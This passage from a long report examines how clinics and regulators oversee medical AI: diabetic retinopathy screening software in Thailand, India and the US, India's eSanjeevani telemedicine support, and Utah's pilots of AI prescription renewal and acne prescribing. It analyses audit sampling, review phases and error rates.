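Stronger models than GPT-4o were already available when the trial began, and GPT-4o is now well behind. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five other models, including OpenAI's o3, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. According to the preprint, the models' answers were more accurate and safer than the clinicians'. A newer model might catch some of the errors that GPT-4o passed with a green tick. It would probably make less difference to the red alerts, because most of their advice was already sound and officers fully followed only a fifth of it.

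## Eye screening in clinics without an eye specialist

Clinic staff who screen people for diabetic eye disease usually cannot check the software's result themselves, because they cannot interpret the picture it analyzed. Vyonne Njeri, by contrast, could listen to the baby's chest with a stethoscope and hear that something was wrong.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of eyes with the severe proliferative form, in which fragile new vessels grow, go blind within five years without treatment. Laser treatment and injections greatly reduce this risk. Specialists use a photograph of the retina to grade the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. They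 also look for macular oedema, which is swelling in the central area of the retina that people use for reading.

A nurse can learn to work the camera in an afternoon, but learning to grade the photographs takes far longer. The grading therefore has to come from outside the clinic, and the nurse becomes an intermediary.

### Three ways to get a photograph read

Before AI, nurses in Thai clinics looked at patients' eye photographs first and then sent them to remote specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) interviewed nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* and found that most felt able to spot disease but not to say how severe it was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. Nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist usually replied one to two weeks later. Some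 nurses sent worrying images by instant message and got an answer within days, or occasionally hours. If a nurse overlooked signs of disease, that patient's images therefore went into the slower email batch.

In another arrangement, an AI reads the image immediately and a specialist confirms the reading. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 7,651 Thai patients. Google's system gave patients a result and a referral recommendation on the spot, but regional retina specialists still read every image as a safety measure. The AI was right about sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases. A 2026 review, *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, describes its performance as comparable to the specialists'. If so, the specialists may have introduced about as many errors as they corrected, though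 they could also notice other eye diseases.

When the AI reads alone, the clinic acts on the result without a specialist seeing the image. Aravind, an Indian eye hospital group, uses Google's software both with and without specialist review. At its vision centres, technicians examine patients and an ophthalmologist (eye doctor) reviews the cases remotely. At diabetes clinics, staff only take the photographs and the software grades them.

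| | Specialist reads | AI reads, specialist confirms | AI reads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the photograph | Nurse | Nurse or technician | Nurse or other clinic staff |
| When the patient can get a result | Days or weeks later | At the visit, subject to correction | At the visit |
| Specialist readings needed | One per patient | One per patient | None, except for audits |
| Who could catch missed disease | The specialist is the only expert reader | The confirming specialist | Nobody, until an audit or the next screening |

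### The first autonomous system

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff took the eye photographs after four hours of training.

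For comparison, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan that shows swelling in the retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with disease that it detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without disease that it cleared) was 90.7%. It detected all 16 cases of proliferative disease. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, and this difference is a good reason to test such software where clinics will use it.

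Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, and Abràmoff headed the company that made IDx-DR, but the comparison suggests that ordinary eye examinations miss more cases than one might expect.

The software checked the quality of each photograph within seconds and alerted the operator if it was unusable. After three failures, it recommended drops to widen the pupil, which about a quarter of participants needed. Even so, it gave no result for 33 of the 852 people whom the reading centre had graded, and ten of those 33 had more than mild disease. Withholding a result protects these patients only if they then see a specialist. The system has helped to find 183 of 208 cases (88%) if all ten do, but only 83% if none does, which is below the trial's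 target of 85%.

The software also did not check for other diseases, so it did not flag six people whose photographs showed a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. These are small numbers, but a patient who hears that the test found nothing may conclude that their eyes are healthy.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Beede and colleagues visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to see how nurses used Google's eye-screening system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and screening results could take up to ten weeks. The AI could in principle produce a result in under ten minutes.

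The software rejected more than a fifth of the images because they fell below a fixed standard of quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses who could see no sign of disease in the picture, and some spent time retaking or editing it. A new photograph can supply the missing detail, but editing is riskier because a brightened image might pass the quality check without containing any more information.

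Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she and her colleagues could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. Some newer systems avoid this delay by running offline. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) reports a test of one such system in Liberia.

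Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), written by the lead researcher, reports that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical record, and the clinic no longer referred these patients automatically. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey and made good use of the specialists' time, since they were reading the images that the software could not.

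### Accuracy and rejected images since then

Unreadable images remained a problem. By the time of Brant and colleagues' study, Google's system had screened about 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The researchers, many of them Google employees, drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, and three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph. The software rejected 20.9% of the 4,537 photographs, almost the same proportion as in Thailand, and 32.5% of those from people over 60.

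The ophthalmologists found only 13.1% of the photographs unreadable. The software therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that they could grade, more than a third of its 947 rejections. Patients whose photographs were rejected were entitled to a referral, as were those with moderate or worse disease or macular oedema. The system is supposed to save specialists' time, but if staff never replaced the rejected photographs with better ones, rejections would account for roughly half of all referrals.

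On photographs that could be graded, the software's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four patients' severe disease as moderate, but moderate disease also led to referral, so all 146 people with severe or proliferative disease were referred. By the rule of three, this is good evidence that the true rate of missed referrals is below about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this serious, so at a rate of 2% it would have missed about 450 more.

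Two features of the study probably make the software look more accurate than it is. Brant and colleagues left out images on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, and these may have been the hardest ones. The ophthalmologists also worked from ordinary photographs, which often do not show macular oedema. In the IDx-DR trial, the reading centre saw it in photographs of only six of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. Auditors who use the same photographs as the software cannot detect disease that is not visible in them.

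A smaller Indian study shows the danger of choosing an AI system because it rejects few images. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), the AI graded 99.5% of eyes at a community health centre in Moga. Human graders thought 50 of the 686 eyes were unreadable, and the published figures imply that the AI graded 46 of those anyway. Many of the 50 had cataracts, which cloud the view of the retina. The AI detected 78.9% of disease that needed referral and only 26.5% of macular oedema.

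Better photography is a safer way to reduce rejections. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics. Published accuracy figures often don't account for unusable images. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, cites an earlier count of about 31 studies that excluded unreadable images from their results.

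### How many referred patients reach a specialist

A correct reading does nothing for a patient who never gets treated. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined six studies of how many referred patients went to their appointment:

| Study | With AI | Comparison | What the comparison group had |
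|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people | 64% | 22% | Routine referral without a screening result |
| US, adults | 55% | 19% | Routine referral without a screening result |
| US, adults | 36% | 12% | Remote reading by a person |
| Rwanda | 52% | 40% | A result from a person 3–5 days later |
| China | 78% | 58% | Reading by a person |
| Thailand | 89% | 71% or 77% | Reading by a person |

Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group. They found that, overall, AI screening brought in about one more patient for every four referred, but rated the evidence as low-certainty because the studies differed so much.

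The largest differences come from the least fair comparisons. In the two studies with routine referral, patients in the AI group had just learned that they might have eye disease or, in the adult study, that the software could not read their photographs. The other patients had only heard that people with diabetes should get their eyes checked. Some programmes also telephoned patients or sent them reminders, which would probably improve attendance whether software or a person had read the photographs.

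The Rwandan trial gives the clearest evidence on how waiting for a human grader affects referral attendance. It used AI to decide who needed a referral, then randomly assigned those patients to hear the result immediately or after a person had graded the image. Of the patients told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but it is plausible, because a nurse can talk to a patient who is still in the room.

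Speed can therefore make up for some loss of accuracy. Suppose a remote specialist detects every case of disease but returns results late, and 39.6% of those patients attend. Out of 100 people with disease, about 40 reach treatment. If an AI detects only 87 of them but returns results sooner, and 51.5% attend, about 45 reach treatment. On these figures, which come from different countries, the AI would need to detect only about 77% of cases to match the specialist. Comparing accuracy alone would favour the arrangement that treats fewer people. Faster results do not excuse poor software, however, and a clinic could also speed up its specialists.

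Brant and colleagues do not report how many of their 22,200 patients reached treatment. India's national programme is also expanding. *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, says MadhuNetrAI, which grades retinal photographs taken by non-specialists, has benefited 7,100 patients at 38 facilities. It does not give the tool's accuracy or the number of patients who saw a specialist.

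### What the person at the clinic still does

When software replaces the specialist, someone still has to take a usable photograph. This may become harder, because the specialists in the Indian study could read many photographs that the software rejected.

The software receives only a picture of the retina, so the nurse also has to notice other important information, such as that the patient lost part of their vision yesterday. In the Thai study of 7,651 patients, poor eyesight was a separate reason for referral, whatever the AI found. Such a rule lets a nurse act without interpreting the image. A remote specialist could have asked about symptoms or spotted signs of another disease, but an autonomous system that grades only retinopathy does neither, so the clinic needs more rules of this kind.

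Results are harder to explain in a clinic without an eye specialist. At Australian clinics, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* found that the software's reports were easy to interpret, but some staff knew too little about eyes to discuss abnormal findings with confidence. They could read out "refer" but might not be able to say how serious the problem was. In the 2025 study *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, staff told patients beforehand that only the AI would analyse the photographs and that their nurse or doctor would not assess them. This is honest about what the nurse cannot judge, but patients still need someone who can answer their questions.

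Clinic staff can arrange follow-up without knowing anything about the retina, and judging by the attendance figures, this may be where they can do the most good. They can book the appointment before the patient leaves, find out whether the patient can get there, and call if the patient misses it.

The part of a nurse's job most at risk is objecting to a result. A Thai nurse who was worried about an image could message a specialist and get an opinion, whereas a nurse using autonomous software can retake the photograph but has no way to challenge the result. Some nurses in Beede and colleagues' study hoped the AI's results would help them persuade doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. But if the AI's result differs from the nurse's reading, those doctors have another reason to dismiss hers.

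One solution is to let nurses add referrals but not cancel them. A nurse who thinks an image looks wrong could send the patient to a specialist even if the software found nothing. This would produce more unnecessary appointments, but it could not cause the clinic to miss disease that the software had found. Nurses who could also cancel referrals might overrule correct readings, as the reviewers of g-AMIE's diagnoses sometimes did.

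### eSanjeevani

Patients using India's national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, consult a doctor either with a health worker's help or directly. In the first arrangement, a health worker sits with the patient at a local health centre and connects them to a doctor or specialist at a larger facility. IMPRI's *eSanjeevani* says this accounts for over 93% of the service's use. The service began in November 2019, and IANS's *eSanjeevani facilitates over 43 cr telemedicine consultations till November* reports a minister's figure of more than 430 million consultations.

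The health worker can help a remote doctor much more than a nurse can help eye-screening software. The doctor can ask the worker to retake the patient's temperature, press on the patient's abdomen or repeat a question in the local language. The worker can also tell the doctor that the patient looks much sicker than the doctor would expect from the numbers.

Since March 2023, the service has included AI support from Wadhwani AI. The health worker fills in a structured form, and the software suggests possible diagnoses and treatments to the doctor. It covers 31 differential diagnoses. If Wilson's disease is not among them, the software cannot suggest it for the woman with the tremor, no matter how well the health worker fills in the form.

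The form's structure probably helps, because it can remind the worker to ask how long a fever has lasted. But a wrong answer on a form is harder to notice than a blurred photograph, because it looks like any other answer. If the worker leaves out a symptom, the doctor and the software may both reach the same wrong diagnosis from the incomplete record. The doctor may then take the matching result as independent confirmation.

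The Press Information Bureau reports that the service handled 282 million consultations between April 2023 and November 2025, and that AI-recommended diagnoses helped in 12 million of them, or about 4%. Elsewhere in the same document, it says that all 282 million had AI-assisted differential diagnosis. The lower figure is probably closer to the number of patients for whom the software proposed a diagnosis. Neither figure measures how often the proposed diagnosis was right or how often the doctor accepted it. There appears to be no published independent evaluation of the AI support, which is a serious gap for a system used this widely.

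### Checking the system when nobody can check the reading

A clinic that cannot check an individual eye reading can still have good reasons to rely on the system, but those reasons have to come from tests of many readings, beginning before the clinic uses the software. Abràmoff and colleagues finalized the software and set its performance targets before their trial, so they could not adjust either to suit the results. A health provider should also test the system with its own cameras, staff and patients.

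The tests support only the use they covered. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only to detect more than mild disease. A nurse can check a patient's age and history without knowing anything about retinas. The manufacturer has accepted liability by contract for use within these limits, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

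Specialists can then audit a sample. Brant and colleagues' audit needed about 13,600 gradings, or about 2% of the 600,000 needed for a specialist to read one photograph from each patient. It was still slow to reveal problems because severe disease is uncommon, and the sample included only about eight severe cases a quarter. If the software's sensitivity for severe disease fell from 97% to 85%, there would still be a 27% chance that a quarter's sample contained no missed cases of severe disease. The provider could find out sooner by sampling more high-risk patients, as long as it also kept a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

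The provider can spot some warning signs without a specialist. If a clinic's image rejection rate doubles in a week, the camera may be dirty or a new member of staff may need help. A sudden drop in referrals might mean that a software update has gone wrong. The provider can calculate these figures every day for every clinic, but cannot tell from them which patients got a wrong answer.

Tracking patients' outcomes is also essential, though it reveals false alarms much faster than missed disease. A specialist who examines a referred patient soon learns whether the referral was necessary. A patient the software wrongly cleared may not be screened again for a year, and may lose some sight in the meantime. Audits therefore have to include patients with normal results.

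Human supervision works unusually well for diabetic retinopathy because specialists have an agreed grading scale and can apply it to the same photograph the software analyzed. The disease is also common enough among people with diabetes for an audit to find cases. A positive reading leads to an examination by a specialist before any treatment starts.

An assistant that can propose any diagnosis has few of these advantages. It might recognise pneumonia very well and Wilson's disease poorly, and an average score would not show this. A random sample of 4,537 patients would probably include nobody with Wilson's disease. The transcript may also lack something important, and auditors may disagree about the right care, as the doctors who rated visits in Kenya often did.

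Some parts of an open-ended assistant could still be narrow enough to test. A health provider could measure how often the assistant sends patients with chest pain to hospital, or check its drug doses against fixed limits. eSanjeevani's list of 31 diagnoses is short enough to audit one condition at a time. Doctors could examine a random sample of patients in person soon after the remote consultation. There have already been 12 million AI-assisted consultations, so it would not be difficult to find enough patients with the common conditions.

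## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing with shrinking medical review

When eye-screening software finds disease, a specialist examines the patient before any treatment starts. In Utah, several companies have permission to test software that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy, eventually without a doctor approving each one. Doctronic's chatbot renews drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. Nolla Health's app goes further by assessing acne and starting treatment. In both pilots, doctors approve every prescription at first and check fewer as the software builds up a record.

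### How Utah waives a rule

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign an agreement setting aside a state rule while one company tests one product. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medicine, this is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the Office may extend it twice or cancel it at any time for any reason.

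The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out Doctronic's terms. All the parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. The Division promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the terms. Patients can still sue, and laws that the agreement does not waive still apply. Before the chatbot discusses a renewal, it must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state.

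### Doctronic's renewals

The service opened in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription. The chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug, change a dose or supply controlled substances. It must pass anything complicated or contradictory to a doctor.

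The agreement divided the pilot into three phases. Doctors would review renewals before release for the first 250 patients, review them after release for the next 1,000, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase.

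The Office later tightened the first phase by requiring 250 filled prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move to the next phase, and the Office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly allergy and blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. But even 250 renewals without a serious error would not rule out a serious error rate of about 1%, by the rule of three.

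The reviewing doctor sees what the chatbot gathered, so they can check whether a renewal makes sense given the patient's answers, but not whether those answers are true. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic should also be required to have access to the patient's existing medical record. It compares this with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many doctors renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

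### The licensing board's letter

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter to the Office, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending it immediately. The board argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The letter is dated 20 April, though AP dates it to March, when the Office's director, Zach Boyd, explained the pilot at a board meeting.

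The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of the Division pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and told its members that such letters may come only from public meetings.

The state's reply dealt well with the risk as it stood in April, but the board was objecting to renewals without a doctor's assessment, which had not yet begun. The state said the software would have to be shown to be safe before those began, so how well the reply answers the board's concern depends on how good the safety test is.

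The state took butalbital and flecainide off Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, can cause dependence. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, can also cause dangerous ones in people with certain heart conditions. Blood thinners stayed on the list. The Office also set up a working group with the board, which now discusses new proposals before the Office approves them.

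### Doctronic's first results

When the pilot began, a state spokesperson told Axios (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026) that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's data. That figure probably comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. Treating a new urgent-care complaint, such as a sore throat, is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

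Figures from the pilot's first five months were lower. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The 97% agreement rate is inflated because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The second doctor would probably also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. But the second doctor usually thought the first had been too demanding, so many of the original disagreements were probably not errors by the AI.

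The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor. Doctors thought this was right in 69% of cases and overly cautious in 31%. If those percentages apply to all the requests it passed on, the AI and the first doctor agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests. The pilot's agreement rate can therefore be given as 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on which cases and which doctors are counted.

Doctronic's own doctors made all these judgements, though the Office has begun an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients an unnecessary referral to a doctor, but the software could also approve renewals for some patients who should see one. The agreement rates from the first five months would then describe an older version of the software.

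After about three months, the Office said in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the chatbot. The Office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

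### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla began treating patients on 5 October 2026. Adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne scan their faces with its app and answer health questions. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay (2026). It must turn away or pass to a doctor anyone who has severe acne, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsafe. The Office calls these exclusions hard stops. The software cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects.

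| Stage of review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription before release | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients, with two doctors |
| Every prescription after the fact | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A sample after the fact | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

Press accounts of the Nolla pilot differ on several of these points. HealthDay mentions one doctor in the first stage, but the Office's FAQ says two independent Utah-licensed doctors must approve each prescription, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also reports two. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, while the FAQ lists weekly reviews and monthly samples. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports about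 500 patients in the second stage, which is probably the total of 100 in the first stage and 400 in the second.

The FAQ also confirms the reported 95% threshold. To leave the first stage, a pilot of this kind must show at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". This appears to conflict with a first stage of only 100 patients, unless the Office also counts repeat prescriptions or cases from before the launch.

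Requiring two doctors is an improvement. If each independently caught 60% of bad prescriptions, together they would catch 84%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because both see the same photographs and the same AI recommendation.

### Whose name is on the prescription

In both pilots, a licensed doctor is the prescriber of record even when the software decides alone. According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for problems the software causes. The Office also requires companies to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI.

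A pharmacist can call the doctor named on the prescription, and an injured patient can sue that doctor, but the doctor may not have read the prescription. The Office says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". Yet under Doctronic's agreement, the Division will not discipline a doctor for relying on the AI if the doctor is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

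Nolla's pilot has another safeguard. According to HealthDay, relaying the Los Angeles Times, a doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews because Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval. As an outsider, this doctor, who is not the prescriber, could notice if the company's reviewers were approving everything. That matters because reviewers at Doctronic work for the company they are judging. How much this protects patients depends on whether the doctor reads the cases and can stop the pilot from moving to the next stage.

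### What 95% agreement can prove

If doctors agree with Nolla's software in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. With 285 agreements in 300 cases, the range narrows to about 92% to 97%.

A pass mark on a sample this small will sometimes give the wrong result:

| True agreement rate | Chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 cases |
|---|---|
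| 90% | 6% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |

A system that truly agrees with doctors only 92% of the time would pass nearly one time in five. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal tests, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96% would still fail about one time in five. To be confident from 100 cases that the true rate is at least 95%, the Office would need agreement in all of them.

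Agreement also depends on how similar the patients are. If 95 of 100 patients need the same cream, software that prescribes it to everyone will reach 95% agreement but be wrong about the other five. The rule against missed hard stops is meant to catch the most dangerous of these errors, but it works only if enough patients should trigger a hard stop. If only ten of the first 100 should, and the software stops all ten, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as about a quarter.

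A doctor who accepts bad advice, as many did in the wrong-advice experiments, also counts as agreeing. Suppose an earlier doctor had mistaken the 24-year-old woman's tremor for a harmless one and prescribed propranolol for it, along with sertraline for her low mood. Both drugs are on Doctronic's list. If she said that they helped a little and that nothing had changed, the chatbot might renew both and a reviewing doctor might well agree, while her Wilson's disease went untreated. If she mentioned her slurred speech, the chatbot should pass her to a doctor, but she might not think her speech was relevant to a request for more tablets.

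In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it expects companies to publish how often the AI and doctors disagree, compared with how often doctors disagree with each other. If two dermatologists choose different creams for one patient in ten, 90% agreement with the AI may be as good as can be expected, but the same rate would be poor if dermatologists almost never differed. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the doctors and the AI share. To find those, the companies would need to learn what happened to the patients.

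### What a 10% sample can find

In the third stage, doctors no longer see most prescriptions. Suppose the software issues 1,000 in a month and two of them are seriously wrong. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes neither is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) ≈ 0.81

so the sample contains at least one of them only about 19% of the time. With a 5% sample, the least that Doctronic's agreement allows, the chance is about 10%.

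The reviewer must also recognise the error. If a reviewer notices half of the bad prescriptions they read, the chance of catching at least one falls from 19% to about 10%. If the software keeps making two such errors a month, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one within a year, by which time 24 patients will have had a seriously wrong prescription.

Sampling works much better for common faults. If a bad software update made 50 of the 1,000 prescriptions wrong, a 10% sample would almost certainly include some of them. To catch rarer errors, doctors could also review every renewal of a blood thinner.

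The second stage avoids the sampling problem because doctors review every prescription, but a Nolla patient may use the wrong cream for up to a week before a doctor checks the prescription. With most acne creams, this means some redness or peeling. A week on the wrong heart drug could be fatal, so a review schedule that is reasonable for acne creams can be reckless in a pilot that covers riskier drugs.

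### What adverse-event reports add

Reports of harm can come from any patient, including the 90% whose prescriptions nobody reviewed. Under the Office's rules for pilots like Nolla's, a company must tell the state about a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The software must then stop prescribing on its own, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription.

These reports could easily be more useful than the sample. As a guess, a seriously wrong prescription might have a one-in-four chance of causing harm that someone recognises and reports. If so, in a month with two bad prescriptions, the 10% sample and the reports together would reveal at least one 54% of the time, compared with 19% for the sample alone. But the reports would arrive only after patients had been harmed.

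Some errors will never produce a report. If a blood pressure tablet has stopped working, the patient may feel fine until they have a stroke years later, and the stroke may never be linked to the prescription renewal. A patient whose rash was misdiagnosed as acne may stop using the cream and delete the app.

Nolla has a better chance than most clinics of noticing that kind of failure. KSL reports that its patients have weekly check-ins and that the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. Pharmacists are another check on Doctronic, since they see every renewal, labeled as AI-generated, and can send it to a doctor. They can spot a dangerous combination of drugs, but they can't tell from a prescription that the original diagnosis was wrong.

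### Access, cost and risk

Supporters of the pilots point first to how hard it is to see a doctor. Doctronic's proposal to the state notes that all but five Utah counties have at least some areas with too few primary care doctors. According to Nolla's figures, reported by KDXU, the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, and 11 counties have no dermatologist. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus around $50 a month for custom-mixed medicine, while HealthDay puts a typical dermatologist visit at $150 to $300.

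A missed renewal can also do harm. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment may go without for weeks. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US occur because patients don't take their medicines, and that about 30% of the problem arises because patients have trouble getting prescriptions. Easier renewals would probably prevent far fewer than 30% of these deaths, because some of these patients cannot afford the drug even when they have a prescription.

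The board describes a refill as a fresh clinical assessment, which is closer to good practice than to usual practice. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. A chatbot that asks about side effects and interactions every time could be more thorough than a busy doctor clicking "approve". Nobody has yet compared patient outcomes under the two approaches, and the pilot has no comparison group of patients whose doctors renew their prescriptions in the usual way.

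The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP that when he sees patients after six months, their health has often changed, and that a blood thinner can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state replies that the chatbot asks about new problems and that patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The chatbot's questions help if the patient knows what to mention, but Amy Zhang, the fictional patient in Google's study, almost left out her coffee-ground vomit.

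The American Medical Association says that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising medicine on its own should meet the same very high standards as people, and that he doesn't think it can. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, told AP that the opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors have an interest in who may prescribe, but the companies have at least as large an interest on the other side. Neither interest changes whether ulcers make blood thinners dangerous.

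Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The best reply is that the first phase was itself a way to collect such data, with a doctor reviewing each decision before it reached the patient. That reply holds only while doctors review every decision in advance. AP also reported that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot, and that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought authorisation.

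According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello sees meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot, including the early reviews. The state had not rushed the pilot, which was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Doctronic's initial 12-month agreement ran until October 2026, and the pilot could continue after that only if the Office agreed.

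The low-risk argument is much stronger for Nolla than for Doctronic, because some acne treatments are already sold without a prescription and a patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it and recover. The Office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has also approved August AI, which will renew prescriptions for long-term illnesses, and Expect Fitness, which will offer pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

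Nolla hopes to go beyond acne. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he would like the acne service to accept patients from the age of 13. He also said that the company is exploring birth control and that AI shows promise for treating urinary infections and influenza. A good record with acne creams would be weak evidence that the software was safe for these other uses. A urinary infection that has spread to the kidneys needs urgent treatment, and a doctor's review a week later may come too late.

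## AI assistants that patients bring to their doctor

Utah's pilots run on terms that a state office wrote and can cancel, but a patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms at home is using a system that her clinic has never assessed and may not know about. The Spokesman-Review cites a finding by KFF, a health research group, that a third of Americans turn to chatbots for medical guidance.

### Morgan Gleason's new diagnosis

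Morgan Gleason had struggled with an autoimmune disorder for more than a decade before ChatGPT suggested a new diagnosis from 16 years of her medical records. She then got into a clinical trial. Her case has some political significance because her mother, Amy Gleason, advises the US health secretary on bringing AI into health care.

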